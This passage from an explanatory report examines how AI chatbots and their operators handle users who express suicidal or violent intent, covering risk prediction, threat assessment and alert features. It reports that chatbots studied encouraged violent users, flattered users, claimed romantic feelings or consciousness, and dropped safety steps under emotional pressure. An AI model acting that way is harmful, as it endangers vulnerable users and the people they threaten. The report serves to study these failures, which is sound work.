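| Discouraged the act (for self-harm, this includes giving resources) | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

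A chatbot could do more than one of these things, so the columns don't add up to 100%. It was almost as likely to sympathise with a violent user as with a suicidal one. But it discouraged suicidal users from the act more than five times as often as it encouraged them, while it encouraged violent users twice as often as it discouraged them. One man wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he try to bring her back first and take revenge with her beside him.

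One passage of the paper gives 17% as the rate at which chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence. This is probably a mistake, since the introduction and the figure with the full results both give a third, and 17% matches the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. Even 17% would be well above the 9.9% rate for self-harm.

None of these percentages applies to ordinary users, because the researchers sought out people whose conversations had gone badly. A handful of long conversations could also account for many of the 82 violent messages. The researchers checked only a sample of the labels on the chatbot's replies by hand. Across all 28 definitions, the software agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. The gap between 56.4% and 16.7% is probably too wide for labelling errors alone to explain.

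The models were also older. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5, although the researchers couldn't identify the model for nine of the participants. OpenAI has since added GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT, in July 2026, and later released GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's tests suggest that replies to suicidal users had improved even within the GPT-5 series. According to the 2025 heise article *ChatGPT*, that October's version of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI specified in 91% of 1,000 difficult test conversations, compared with 77% for the previous version. However, OpenAI chose both the test and the specification, and the 9% of conversations that failed could still include serious mistakes.

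### Newer models and suicidal teenagers

An independent test from late 2026 is less reassuring. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), twelve clinicians helped design simulated conversations between chatbots and teenagers aged 13 to 17. The clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, many based on real patterns from their practice, each with an opening message and facts the teenager could reveal later. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, Grok 4.7 and models from the Claude and DeepSeek families. A Claude model then scored each conversation against the relevant items on a list of 22 safety criteria.

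The models failed 43.3% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction that told the model it was talking to a teenager and should put safety first, the rate fell to 24.9%. Without the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 62.4% of the time. With it, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest failure rate, at 7.5%.

These numbers look worse than results from single conversations would, because each scenario had several versions, in which the teenager was more or less open or cooperative, and a model failed a criterion if it did so in any version. Without the instruction, the failure rate was 19.9% in individual versions where the teenager accepted help and 23.7% in those where the teenager declined it. The scoring model was also imperfect, though it agreed fairly well with clinicians on a small sample.

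The added instruction made little difference on some subjects, including suicide. When a teenager hinted at suicide without saying so, the models failed to respond properly in 52% of cases, with or without the instruction. The failure rate stayed close to 75% for self-harm but fell from 54% to 15% for emotional dependence on the chatbot. Models can easily follow an instruction not to act like a girlfriend, but telling them to put safety first doesn't help when they haven't recognised the danger.

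The clinicians' standard was also higher than OpenAI's. They wanted a chatbot to find out whether the teenager was safe at that moment, what they intended, whether they had the means to do it, whether they had recently hurt themselves, and who could help. A reply modelled on OpenAI's approved samples, with sympathy and a crisis line but no questions, might well fail on some of these points. Part of the 75% may therefore come from replies that were kind and harmless but incomplete.

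Mock and colleagues tested the models through their programming interfaces, not through the apps that teenagers use, which can add protections such as crisis banners, age estimates and alerts to parents. But these protections don't guarantee a good result. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers in October 2026 and found that it failed in five key areas.

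SAFE-Teen covers teenagers in danger from themselves or from other people, such as an abusive relative. The risk areas it describes don't include a teenager who threatens someone else, so its results can't show whether newer models still encourage violent users as often as Moore and colleagues found.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can fail late in a conversation, probably in part because of how language models work. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After hundreds of affectionate or conspiratorial messages, another agreeable reply fits the pattern better than a sudden objection. Those messages can outweigh a safety rule that would easily determine the answer to a single question.

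The chat logs are consistent with this. Moore and colleagues found flattery or uncritical agreement in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was conscious. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. These are correlations. People who were already deeply attached may have written more romantic messages and more messages overall.

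Mock and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly. They ran a conversation until the chatbot set a limit, then copied it and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, so any systematic difference afterwards was due to that reply. When the teenager put emotional pressure on the chatbot instead of accepting the limit, failures rose by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for mental health diagnosis and 9.7 for medication advice. The instruction about teenagers reduced these effects but didn't remove them. The largest increases concerned medical and drug advice, so they are only indirect evidence of how a chatbot would respond to a persistent user who wants to die or hurt someone.

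Without the instruction, failures on emotional dependence also rose by 17.6 points when the teenager turned down a suggestion to talk to somebody else. The written reasoning that some models produce before they answer suggests why. In about 6% of cases, a model noticed a risk but decided to skip or postpone a step that the clinicians required, almost always because the teenager had refused it earlier. Replies failed in 68% of these cases. One model wrote that the teenager didn't want to tell anyone or call anywhere, and concluded that it shouldn't push. Grok 4.7 recognised that a teenager was still thinking about self-harm and chose not to ask about it.

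Respecting a refusal is normally polite, and in its rules OpenAI also asks the assistant not to be pushy. But a suicidal person may refuse help because they are suicidal. A trained counsellor would probably accept the refusal for the moment and return to the subject later.

Another difficulty is that the evidence of danger is scattered through the conversation. In SAFE-Teen, the models' reasoning seldom left out a worrying detail. At the start of a conversation, it identified such details as a safety concern 69% of the time and mentioned them without identifying the danger 30% of the time. After the teenager had explained everything plainly, the 69% rose to 89%. OpenAI's safety summaries should help with scattered evidence, but they seem less likely to help when an assistant has identified the danger and gives way under pressure.

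When a model noticed a risk but didn't plan everything the situation required, its reply failed 58% of the time, not much better than the 66% when it noticed nothing. When it planned every necessary step, its reply failed 14% of the time. The cases in which a model planned well may have been easier, but the size of the difference suggests that developers should train models to respond to risks as well as spot them.

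### When ending the chat makes sense

If long conversations weaken safeguards, an operator has a reason to end some of them, because the chatbot can't encourage a user once the conversation is over. Based on the figures from the delusional-spirals study, ending conversations would prevent more harm with violent users than with suicidal ones, because the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts more than three times as often. It also stops a user from assembling a plan from many answers that don't look dangerous individually.

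Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off someone in crisis effectively abandons them, and that this may itself be a harm. A suicidal person who has told nobody else may take the end of the conversation as one more rejection. If the conversation continues, the assistant can also give the crisis line again, or detect that the person has become calmer or more determined.

Much of this also applies to a violent user. Saltz and Leibowicz were writing about suicide, but a man furious with his brother-in-law at midnight may also be in crisis and have nobody else to talk to. According to clinical research cited by Moore and colleagues, patients can benefit from talking about thoughts of harming others, as they can from talking about suicide. Poddar broke off treatment after his therapists tried to have him confined, and an assistant that shuts a user out can similarly lose a dangerous person's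 trust.

Ending a chat also leaves reviewers with a shorter record from which to judge the threat. OpenAI says that users don't always mention the target, means and timing of planned violence, and that it allows for this when it decides whether to call the police. If ChatGPT ends the conversation at the first clear sign of fixation, the user will probably reveal even less. The user can then open another company's assistant, where no one has seen the earlier messages.

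The better reason for treating suicidal and violent users differently is therefore the quality of the assistant's replies. Staying in the chat helps a suicidal person only if the assistant keeps discouraging the act, and in the delusional-spirals study it encouraged or facilitated self-harm about one time in ten. Ending a violent user's chat early is the safer choice if newer models still encourage one violent user in three, but in many cases it will do more harm than good if they can calm violent users as reliably as OpenAI wants them to comfort suicidal ones. OpenAI hasn't published the test results that would settle this.

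The case for ending a chat is clearest when a user keeps asking for help with an attack after several refusals, since the assistant can offer little except another refusal. The case is much weaker when someone keeps returning to their anger but doesn't ask for practical help. OpenAI's word "fixating" could cover both. An operator that ends the chat could also give the user a crisis line and invite them to come back to talk about something other than the attack.

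## Judging how serious a statement is: suicide risk and threat assessment

Offering a crisis line is such a small step that an assistant can do it for almost anybody who mentions suicide. Reading someone's messages, closing their account or sending police to their home needs a better reason, so the operator has to judge how likely the user is to act. Clinicians have a method for assessing suicide risk. Investigators use a separate method for violence, called threat assessment, to judge from behaviour and circumstances whether someone is moving towards an attack. Both methods rely on answers to questions and on outside facts, which are often missing from a chat.

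### The Columbia scale

Clinicians often structure a suicide assessment with the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which researchers at three American universities developed so that everyone would use the same terms. Its five levels of suicidal thinking, from lowest to highest, are a wish to be dead, general thoughts of killing oneself, thoughts that include a method but no intent to act, some intent to act but no plan, and intent with a plan.

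The interviewer starts with the least serious level and works up. In the usual screening version, people who say they have had no thoughts of killing themselves skip the questions about method, intent and plan, but everyone answers a question about past suicidal behaviour. That question covers attempts, attempts that the person abandoned or somebody else interrupted, and preparations. In the full version, the interviewer also asks how often the thoughts come, how long they last, whether the person can control them and what holds the person back.

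The questions about the past matter because a person's worst earlier suicidal thoughts may indicate risk better than their current mood. *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011), the paper that introduced the scale, reports on adolescents whose worst suicidal thoughts had at some point included intent. Their risk of a later attempt was four times the risk associated with current suicidal thoughts or with more severe depression.

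The invented message "I'm going to end my life this weekend" would probably reach the fourth level, since it states intent and a time but no method. To rate it more exactly, the assistant would have to ask whether the user has chosen a method, prepared anything, or tried before. Saltz and Leibowicz note that most AI systems have no access to a user's past behaviour, but an assistant can ask about earlier attempts, as a worried friend would.

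People can also answer such questions without an interviewer. *The Columbia-suicide severity rating scale*, a later paper with nearly the same title, describes a 12-item version cut to six yes-or-no questions, which Mexican participants answered online in Spanish. A chat could include similar questions. But people may not answer honestly. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many hide suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospital treatment. A user who suspects that the operator will call someone has the same reason to answer no.

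### How well anyone can predict suicide

A level on the scale describes what a person has been thinking, but it is much harder to tell whether they will act. In *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors*, Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of attempts to predict suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and suicide deaths. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome and had not improved over that time.

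The studies behind that finding rarely tested several risk factors together, and they lasted nearly ten years on average. Clinicians weigh many facts at once to judge a person's risk over the next few days, and these studies were poorly suited to measuring that.

Clinicians predict suicide attempts somewhat better than chance. Researchers often measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who later attempted suicide had a higher risk rating than one who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect rater 1. MGH Psychiatry News' *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* reports that clinicians scored 0.77 with outpatients, 0.64 with inpatients and 0.60 in emergency departments. The scores probably fall because most psychiatric patients in an emergency department are already in serious trouble, which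 makes them harder to tell apart. An operator's reviewers have the same difficulty because they see only the conversations that software has flagged.

Machine learning, which Franklin and colleagues hoped would help, has improved the ranking of patients by risk more than forecasts for individual patients. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 models covering more than 14 million people. Most scored at least 0.80 for overall accuracy, but in most of them, no more than 1% of the people flagged later died by suicide.

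Both results can be true because suicide is rare. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, explain this with the positive likelihood ratio. This ratio is a test's sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) divided by its false alarm rate (the share of everyone else it wrongly flags, or one minus its specificity). A positive result multiplies the odds that a person is a true case by this ratio. A test needs a ratio of 11 to raise a 1% risk to 10%, and a ratio of 99 to raise it to 50%.

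Real models fall short of that. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, analysed 53 studies and found likelihood ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. They then calculated what a ratio of 10 would mean for different groups over a year. In the general population, where about 0.01% of people die by suicide annually, 0.1% of those flagged would die by suicide. Among patients who had just left hospital after self-harm, about 17% of those flagged for suicide would die by suicide, and 66% of those flagged for further self-harm would harm themselves again.

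Some published results look far better because of how the researchers chose their sample. Spittal and colleagues list a British study in which software used medical records to predict which patients would need treatment for self-harm. It flagged 63% of those patients and correctly ruled out 90% of the others, and 61% of the patients it flagged were true cases. But true cases made up a fifth of the sample because the researchers had selected them. If the software performed equally well in a population where 1.5% of people harm themselves, only about 9% of its alerts would be correct.

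Ranking can still help a service decide whom to offer extra care. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the 5% of mental health visits with the highest risk scores accounted for 43% of later suicide attempts and 48% of suicide deaths. Of the patients in that group, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by suicide. A clinic that offered extra care to the whole group would reach nearly half of those who later attempted suicide, but about 19 in 20 of the people it helped would not have attempted suicide in that period anyway.

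### Safety plans in place of risk levels

Because of numbers like these, many specialists have stopped sorting patients into high, medium and low risk. A patient rated low risk may die by suicide, and staff may detain a patient rated high risk whose crisis has already passed. For people who reach hospital after self-harm, Spittal and colleagues recommend that every patient receive a needs assessment, treatment for the risk factors that can change, and proven aftercare.

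A safety plan fits this approach. The patient and a clinician write it together, listing warning signs, ways of coping, people to turn to, emergency contacts and steps to put dangerous means out of reach. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 isn't a safety plan. Fanshawe and Fazel describe safety planning as fairly cheap and promising for reducing suicidal behaviour.

An assistant could do much of this in a chat without predicting anything. It can ask who the user would call at two in the morning and help write down the answer. The harder parts are removing dangerous means, which often takes another person's help, and checking the next day whether the plan worked.

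Other researchers think the retreat from prediction has gone too far. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, note that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against using prediction models for people who have harmed themselves, but that its evidence review included only two studies. They examined 167 models and found tests on new groups of patients for only 14, of which five predicted well. They argue that understaffed services have to prioritize some patients and, without a model, rely on a clinician's impression to do so. Xiao, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide Risk Models Are Ready—Our Health Systems Are Not*, argue that the main obstacle is health systems' lack of shared infrastructure to evaluate, choose and maintain the models.

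The disagreement is largely about rationing. Software can offer crisis lines and safety plans to everyone who might benefit, but an operator has to ration its human reviewers' attention, which requires some ranking by risk.

### Making a threat and posing one

Threat assessment developed largely from the US Secret Service's work of protecting presidents. In *Assassination in the United States* (1999), the psychologist Robert Fein and the Secret Service's Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked prominent public figures, or come close to it, since 1949. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or the police.

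Fein and Vossekuil distinguished making a threat from posing one. People make a threat when they say they will hurt somebody, and pose one when their behaviour shows that they are moving towards an attack. Many people who make threats never move towards an attack, and some people do so without making a threat. A user who writes that he will kill his brother-in-law has made a threat, though not to its target. Whether he poses one depends on what he has been doing. Another user who writes nothing hostile but keeps asking where a particular person will be may be more dangerous.

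Attackers seldom warn their targets, but they often tell someone else, which threat assessors call leakage. In 2002 the Secret Service and the US Department of Education published the final report of their Safe School Initiative, a study of 37 attacks at American schools. In 81% of the attacks, at least one other person, nearly always a friend, schoolmate or sibling, had known that the attacker was considering or planning it. Only 17% of the attackers had threatened their target directly. A chatbot operator can likewise learn of a planned attack from a user who has not threatened the target.

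These studies started with attackers and looked back. They can show that most school attackers told somebody beforehand, which resembles a test's sensitivity, but not how many teenagers say similar things and never attack anyone. Without that number, nobody can work out how likely a single remark is to precede an attack.

Assessors therefore look for several signs together. The forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Warning Behaviors in Threat Assessment*, described eight:

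- pathway: researching, planning or preparing an attack
- fixation: a growing preoccupation with a person or cause
- identification: seeing oneself as a warrior, or modelling oneself on earlier attackers
- novel aggression: a first act of violence, apparently to test one's own ability
- energy burst: a rise in activity connected with the target
- leakage: telling a third party
- last resort: signs that the person feels forced to act and that time is short
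- a directly communicated threat

OpenAI's plan to end chats with users who fixate on violence covers only one of these, and fixation alone is common among people who are merely angry or heartbroken. "I've made up my mind" might be a sign of last resort. Assessors would want to know what the brother-in-law had done, what the user had recently lost, whether the user had a weapon and what might still stop him. They would also talk to his family and colleagues, who might describe him quite differently than he describes himself.

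### How well violence tools predict

Professionals use standard instruments to assess the risk of violence in general, as opposed to an attack on a chosen target. Some instruments produce a score from fixed weights. Others use structured professional judgment, in which the assessor considers a set list of factors and then decides whether the risk is low, moderate or high. Either kind typically takes a team of professionals many hours.

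*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined results for nearly 25,000 people in 13 countries. The instruments for violence had rated 92% of those who later became violent as moderate or high risk, but also 64% of those who did not. Among people rated moderate or high risk, 41% went on to commit violence, compared with 9% of those rated low. The researchers found no sign that structured judgment predicted better or worse than fixed scores.

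The 41% figure for violence is far higher than the 1% for suicide deaths mainly because violence was much more common in the groups studied. In a typical sample, 32% of people became violent during a follow-up that often lasted years. A high-risk rating therefore raised the estimated probability of violence only from about 32% to 41%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Suicide models have higher likelihood ratios, even though their percentages are lower.

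Fazel and colleagues concluded that the instruments are good at identifying people at low risk, and that nobody should detain or release a person based on one instrument alone. Identifying low-risk people is of little use to an operator, because an operator that called every user harmless would be right almost every time.

### Reading a statement and forecasting an act

Software that scans chats has an easier task than any of these tools, because it only has to recognise that a user has expressed an intention. Even so, the model Moore and colleagues used was right less often about violent messages than about suicidal ones. Both kinds of message were also unusually common among the users they studied, so the labels would probably be wrong more often among ordinary users.

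Language models have more difficulty rating how dangerous a statement is than recognising its subject. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which AI systems underestimated suicide risk. If a model also underestimates violent intent, its ratings would put serious cases behind minor ones in the reviewers' queue.

### A worked example

The following example uses assumed numbers to illustrate the effect of rarity. An operator has 100 million users in a given week. Of these, 150,000 (0.15%) sincerely intend to kill themselves, and 1,000 (one in 100,000) sincerely intend to kill or seriously injure someone else. A classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity for both kinds of intent.

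The first rate borrows OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT and ignores its possible errors. The second is the invented rate used earlier for violence. The formula for positive predictive value, with *p* as the share of users who are true cases, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

For self-harm, the classifier correctly flags 90% of 150,000 people, producing 135,000 true alerts. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,850,000 users, producing 998,500 false alerts. As a result, only about 11.9% of alerts are correct.

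On the violence route, the classifier correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 people and wrongly flags 999,990 of the rest. Only 0.09% of the alerts are correct, with 1,111 false alerts for each true one. The table shows the same calculation with higher and lower rates.

| Assumed share of users with the intent | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
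| Suicidal, 0.3% | 270,000 | 997,000 | 21.3% | 3.7 |
| Suicidal, 0.15% | 135,000 | 998,500 | 11.9% | 7.4 |
| Suicidal, 0.05% | 45,000 | 999,500 | 4.3% | 22 |
| Violent, 0.01% | 9,000 | 999,900 | 0.89% | 111 |
| Violent, 0.001% | 900 | 999,990 | 0.09% | 1,111 |
| Violent, 0.0001% | 90 | 999,999 | 0.009% | 11,111 |

The number of false alerts hardly changes from row to row because nearly 100 million users have no such intent in every case. Only the number of true alerts falls. If violent intent were as common as suicidal intent, the same classifier's alerts would be correct equally often for both.

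A more sensitive classifier barely helps. If it caught all 1,000 violent users, the share of correct alerts would rise from 0.09% to 0.1%. Greater specificity helps far more, but to match the self-harm route, where 11.9% of alerts are correct, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless user in 15,000 instead of one in 100.

Human review can increase specificity. Suppose reviewers are as accurate as the classifier and their errors are independent of its errors. They would keep 810 of the 900 true violence alerts and about 10,000 of the false ones, so 7.5% of the remaining cases would be real. But they would have to read a million conversations a week, which at five minutes each would take around 2,100 full-time staff, and the Pulitzer Center described OpenAI's team as tiny. Assuming independent errors is also optimistic, because a short story realistic enough to trigger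 a false alert may also fool a tired reviewer.

An operator could reduce the number of flagged messages by flagging only the most explicit ones, but it would miss people who are vague. Because someone can pose a threat without making one, the people it misses may include some of the most dangerous.

The table's reliability depends mostly on the rates. For suicide there is at least a published estimate, OpenAI's 0.15%. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, applied that rate to all the main chatbots and estimated that Americans had about 12 million conversations involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2025. They called their confidence medium because they assumed that people use every chatbot as they use ChatGPT.

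For violence, the table covers a hundredfold range, and the true figure could lie outside it. Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts to give no estimate when the plausible range is wider than that. They also found deliberate harms especially hard to count, since attackers don't declare themselves and failed attacks go unreported. Despite this uncertainty, violence alerts will be wrong more often than suicide alerts if violent intent is rarer than suicidal intent and the classifier is no better at detecting it.

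The table also counts intentions, and most people who intend to kill themselves don't do it. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide within a couple of years. If the operator's users died by suicide at the general rate Spittal and colleagues used, about 190 of the 100 million would die in an average week. Even if the classifier flagged all of them, they would account for roughly one in 5,900 of that week's suicide alerts.

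### What a false alarm costs

A test may be worth using even if it gives 7.4 false alerts for each true one. An operator's response to those alerts is worthwhile if it does at least 7.4 times as much good for a suicidal user as harm to a user flagged by mistake, and showing a crisis line easily meets that threshold.

*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes a study of American primary care in which health economists used real costs to calculate how often a model's alerts would have to be right to justify the expense. For a safety plan and follow-up phone calls, at least 0.8% of flagged patients would have to be people who would otherwise attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the figure was 1.7%. Models can reach both thresholds, which are far below the accuracy most people would demand of a test.

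Those researchers were weighing money and staff time, and an unneeded phone call does the patient little harm. But a ban or a police visit can hurt the person directly. In the central violence example, an operator that called the police after every alert would send them to 1,111 harmless users for each one with real intent. If a visit prevented an attack in one true case out of ten (another invented figure), the police would make about 11,000 needless visits for each attack prevented. Some of those visits would go badly, and the police would soon stop taking the reports seriously.

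No operator does anything like this. OpenAI makes referrals only after several rounds of filtering, and its criteria leave reviewers some discretion. But the arithmetic shows why the last step needs much more evidence than the first. It also shows why a response that takes little of the user's time can make sense for violence too. If the assistant asks angry users what happened and whether anyone is in danger tonight, a thousand people who were joking lose a few seconds each, and the answers help distinguish them from the one person who wasn't joking.

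An operator that raises its threshold to spare harmless users will miss more of the dangerous ones, and a stranger may die as a result. The formula can't determine how many false alarms are acceptable, because that is a moral choice as well as a statistical one.

### What a chat hides and what it adds

The most obvious thing missing from a chat is tone. People say "I'm going to kill him" about a brother who ate the last of the cake, and among friends a laugh makes the meaning clear, but someone reading a chat has only the surrounding words. Fiction is harder to judge, because a novelist's murderer needs a motive and a victim, and may discuss both in the first person. A user with real intent can also claim to be writing a novel. The opening line of a conversation may show whether the user is writing fiction, but only if the reviewer sees it.

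Operators also may not know whether a user has access to weapons or other dangerous means. Saltz and Leibowicz list such access among the circumstances that raise suicide risk, and threat assessors treat it as basic information. A clinician can ask a spouse about it, and the police can sometimes check a register, but an operator learns of a gun in the house only if the user mentions it.

A long chat history also records short-term changes in symptoms and behaviour that clinicians seldom see. Fanshawe and Fazel note that these changes may signal danger, but that large medical databases miss them while recording diagnoses and background well. Someone who talks to an assistant every night leaves a dated record of them. Their messages may come later and later, or they may stop mentioning a friend. They may begin to describe themselves as a burden to others or as cut off from them. According to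 a theory that Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, those two feelings together can lead to a wish to die.

People may write more candidly to an assistant because they have no audience. People often threaten others to frighten them, but a threat typed to an assistant frightens nobody, which rules out one harmless explanation for the message about the brother-in-law. Other harmless explanations remain, such as letting off steam or testing what the assistant will say, and these are probably more common in private than in front of the intended victim.

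Researchers don't yet know whether months of candid text would improve prediction, and outsiders can't easily study the question. Many of the suicide models in Spittal and colleagues' review came from hospitals or national registers, where researchers could link patients' records to later injuries and deaths. An operator has the text but rarely learns what happened next. When a flagged user stops writing, the operator can't tell from its data whether the person died, recovered or moved to another company's assistant.

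## When a user may be suicidal: whom to tell

Once an operator believes a user may be suicidal, it must decide whether to tell anyone else. It can show the user a crisis line and tell no one, connect them to a counsellor, alert a friend they have chosen, alert a parent, or send emergency services. The more intrusive options can get someone to the user in person, but they give the user less say. For an adult, OpenAI alerts a friend at most, and only if the adult has set this up. The 988 Lifeline, the American crisis line that ChatGPT recommends, sends emergency services in about 2% of calls.

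### A crisis line or a live counsellor

An assistant can show a hotline number without telling anyone else about the user, but the number helps only if the user calls it. ChatGPT often leaves the number out when it talks to teenagers. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that switches on when the company knows or suspects that a user is under 18. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same tests before and after the launch. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that, on prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies before the launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific kind of health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

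ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. For many of them, that may be better advice than calling a hotline, but a teenager without a trusted adult needs a hotline number, and one reply can include both.

In a live handover, the operator would connect the user to a human counsellor in the same window, without a phone call, so someone who couldn't face speaking could keep typing. This is technically plausible, since the 988 Lifeline already answers texts and web chats. But as of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that did it. Claude and Gemini, for example, leave the user to make contact. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, instead stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in late 2025.

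The Lifeline's capacity is one obstacle. According to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), it received 23.3 million contacts between July 2022 and spring 2026, or roughly 120,000 a week. If a fifth of the roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week were in the United States (a guess) and all accepted a handover, the Lifeline's average load would triple. An operator would have to pay for more counsellors or offer the handover only to users who seemed in the greatest danger, and software is poor at identifying them.

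### A friend the user has chosen

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI began letting adults nominate somebody for ChatGPT to alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person gets an invitation and has a week to accept. The feature does nothing until they do.
3. If software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
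4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short email, text or app message. It gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes nothing from the chat.

An adult who enrols therefore gets the human review that OpenAI's 2025 statement didn't offer. OpenAI promises in its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that no reviewer will see the conversation unless ChatGPT has first warned the user. The page refers only to suicide, whereas the announcement referred more broadly to self-harm. If the change is deliberate, someone who injures themselves without wanting to die no longer triggers an alert.

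The warning in the third step may prompt the user to call the friend, which is the best result, and it keeps the company from contacting the friend without the user's knowledge. But a user who regrets what they wrote could presumably remove the contact before the review ends, and a user determined to die might act sooner.

Suppose the user who wrote "I'm going to end my life this weekend" had chosen a sister as their trusted contact. She might hear late on Thursday that the user had discussed suicide in a worrying way, but she wouldn't learn about the weekend. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises her to ask plainly about suicide, to try another way if she gets no answer, and to call emergency services if she thinks the danger is immediate. OpenAI leaves that last decision to her, though she has less information than the reviewers had. A psychiatrist who phoned her under the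 federal health privacy rule could have mentioned the weekend. One line about timing in the alert would help her a good deal and reveal little more about the user.

The user's trusted contact may be asleep or abroad. OpenAI says that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service, and if the contact doesn't respond, nobody goes to the user's home.

A bigger limitation is that the user has to enrol beforehand. In September 2026 an NPR reporter found that neither she nor several other users had seen the feature mentioned (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either. When they asked ChatGPT aloud, it first suggested that they were thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work in voice conversations and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to a user in distress. The company described adoption as good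 but gave no number.

Psychologists who spoke to NPR disagreed about who would use an option to choose a contact in advance. Ursula Whiteside runs a suicide prevention nonprofit whose support groups include people who have survived attempts. Some of them said in focus groups that they would like to choose someone while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden. Someone who has never told anyone about suicidal thoughts may not do so when a chatbot suggests it.

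NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She died before OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature existed, so nobody can know whether she would have named one of them. The feature probably suits people who already have somebody they can be honest with, but people like Rottenberg have the most to gain from it. OpenAI could reach more of them by asking for a contact at sign-up, as a doctor's surgery does, because they might fill in a name on an ordinary day and not think about it again.

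### A parent

OpenAI requires less of teenagers than of adults before it tells someone. In September 2025, it began sending distress alerts to parents whose accounts are linked to their child's. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes raise a false alarm and said it was better to alert a parent than to stay silent. It stays silent when an adult hasn't enrolled a contact. The usual justification for the difference is that parents are responsible for their children, and that a 14-year-old can't be expected to set up a safety net alone.

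OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts and that either can unlink them at any time, so the teenager can refuse or stop the alerts. The parent is notified of the unlinking but gets no more alerts. While the accounts are linked, a parent may also be alerted to signs of disordered eating. An alert about violence follows a ban, whereas a self-harm alert requires only that a reviewer be concerned. The parent doesn't see the chat in either case.

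In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, published on 16 September 2025, Sam Altman (2025) wrote that if a user under 18 is having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI will try to contact the parents and, if it can't reach them, "will contact the authorities in case of imminent harm." Three weeks earlier, the company had said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police. By 29 September, OpenAI was saying it was still working out the step Altman had promised.

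A year later, in October 2026, OpenAI's guide to parental controls described the alerts in detail but included no such step. In it, OpenAI told parents to call emergency services themselves. OpenAI may still have an internal procedure for doing what Altman promised, or it may have dropped the idea. The promise also left open how OpenAI would find the parents of a teenager who has never linked an account, and there is no obvious way to do so.

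Sometimes the parent who receives the alert is the one endangering the child. Tech Edition (2025) noted that OpenAI's announcement of the alerts didn't explain what would happen in that case. Leaving the transcript out of the alert helps a little, because a violent father won't read what his daughter wrote about him, but he will still learn that she has been confiding in someone.

#### Whether the alerts arrive

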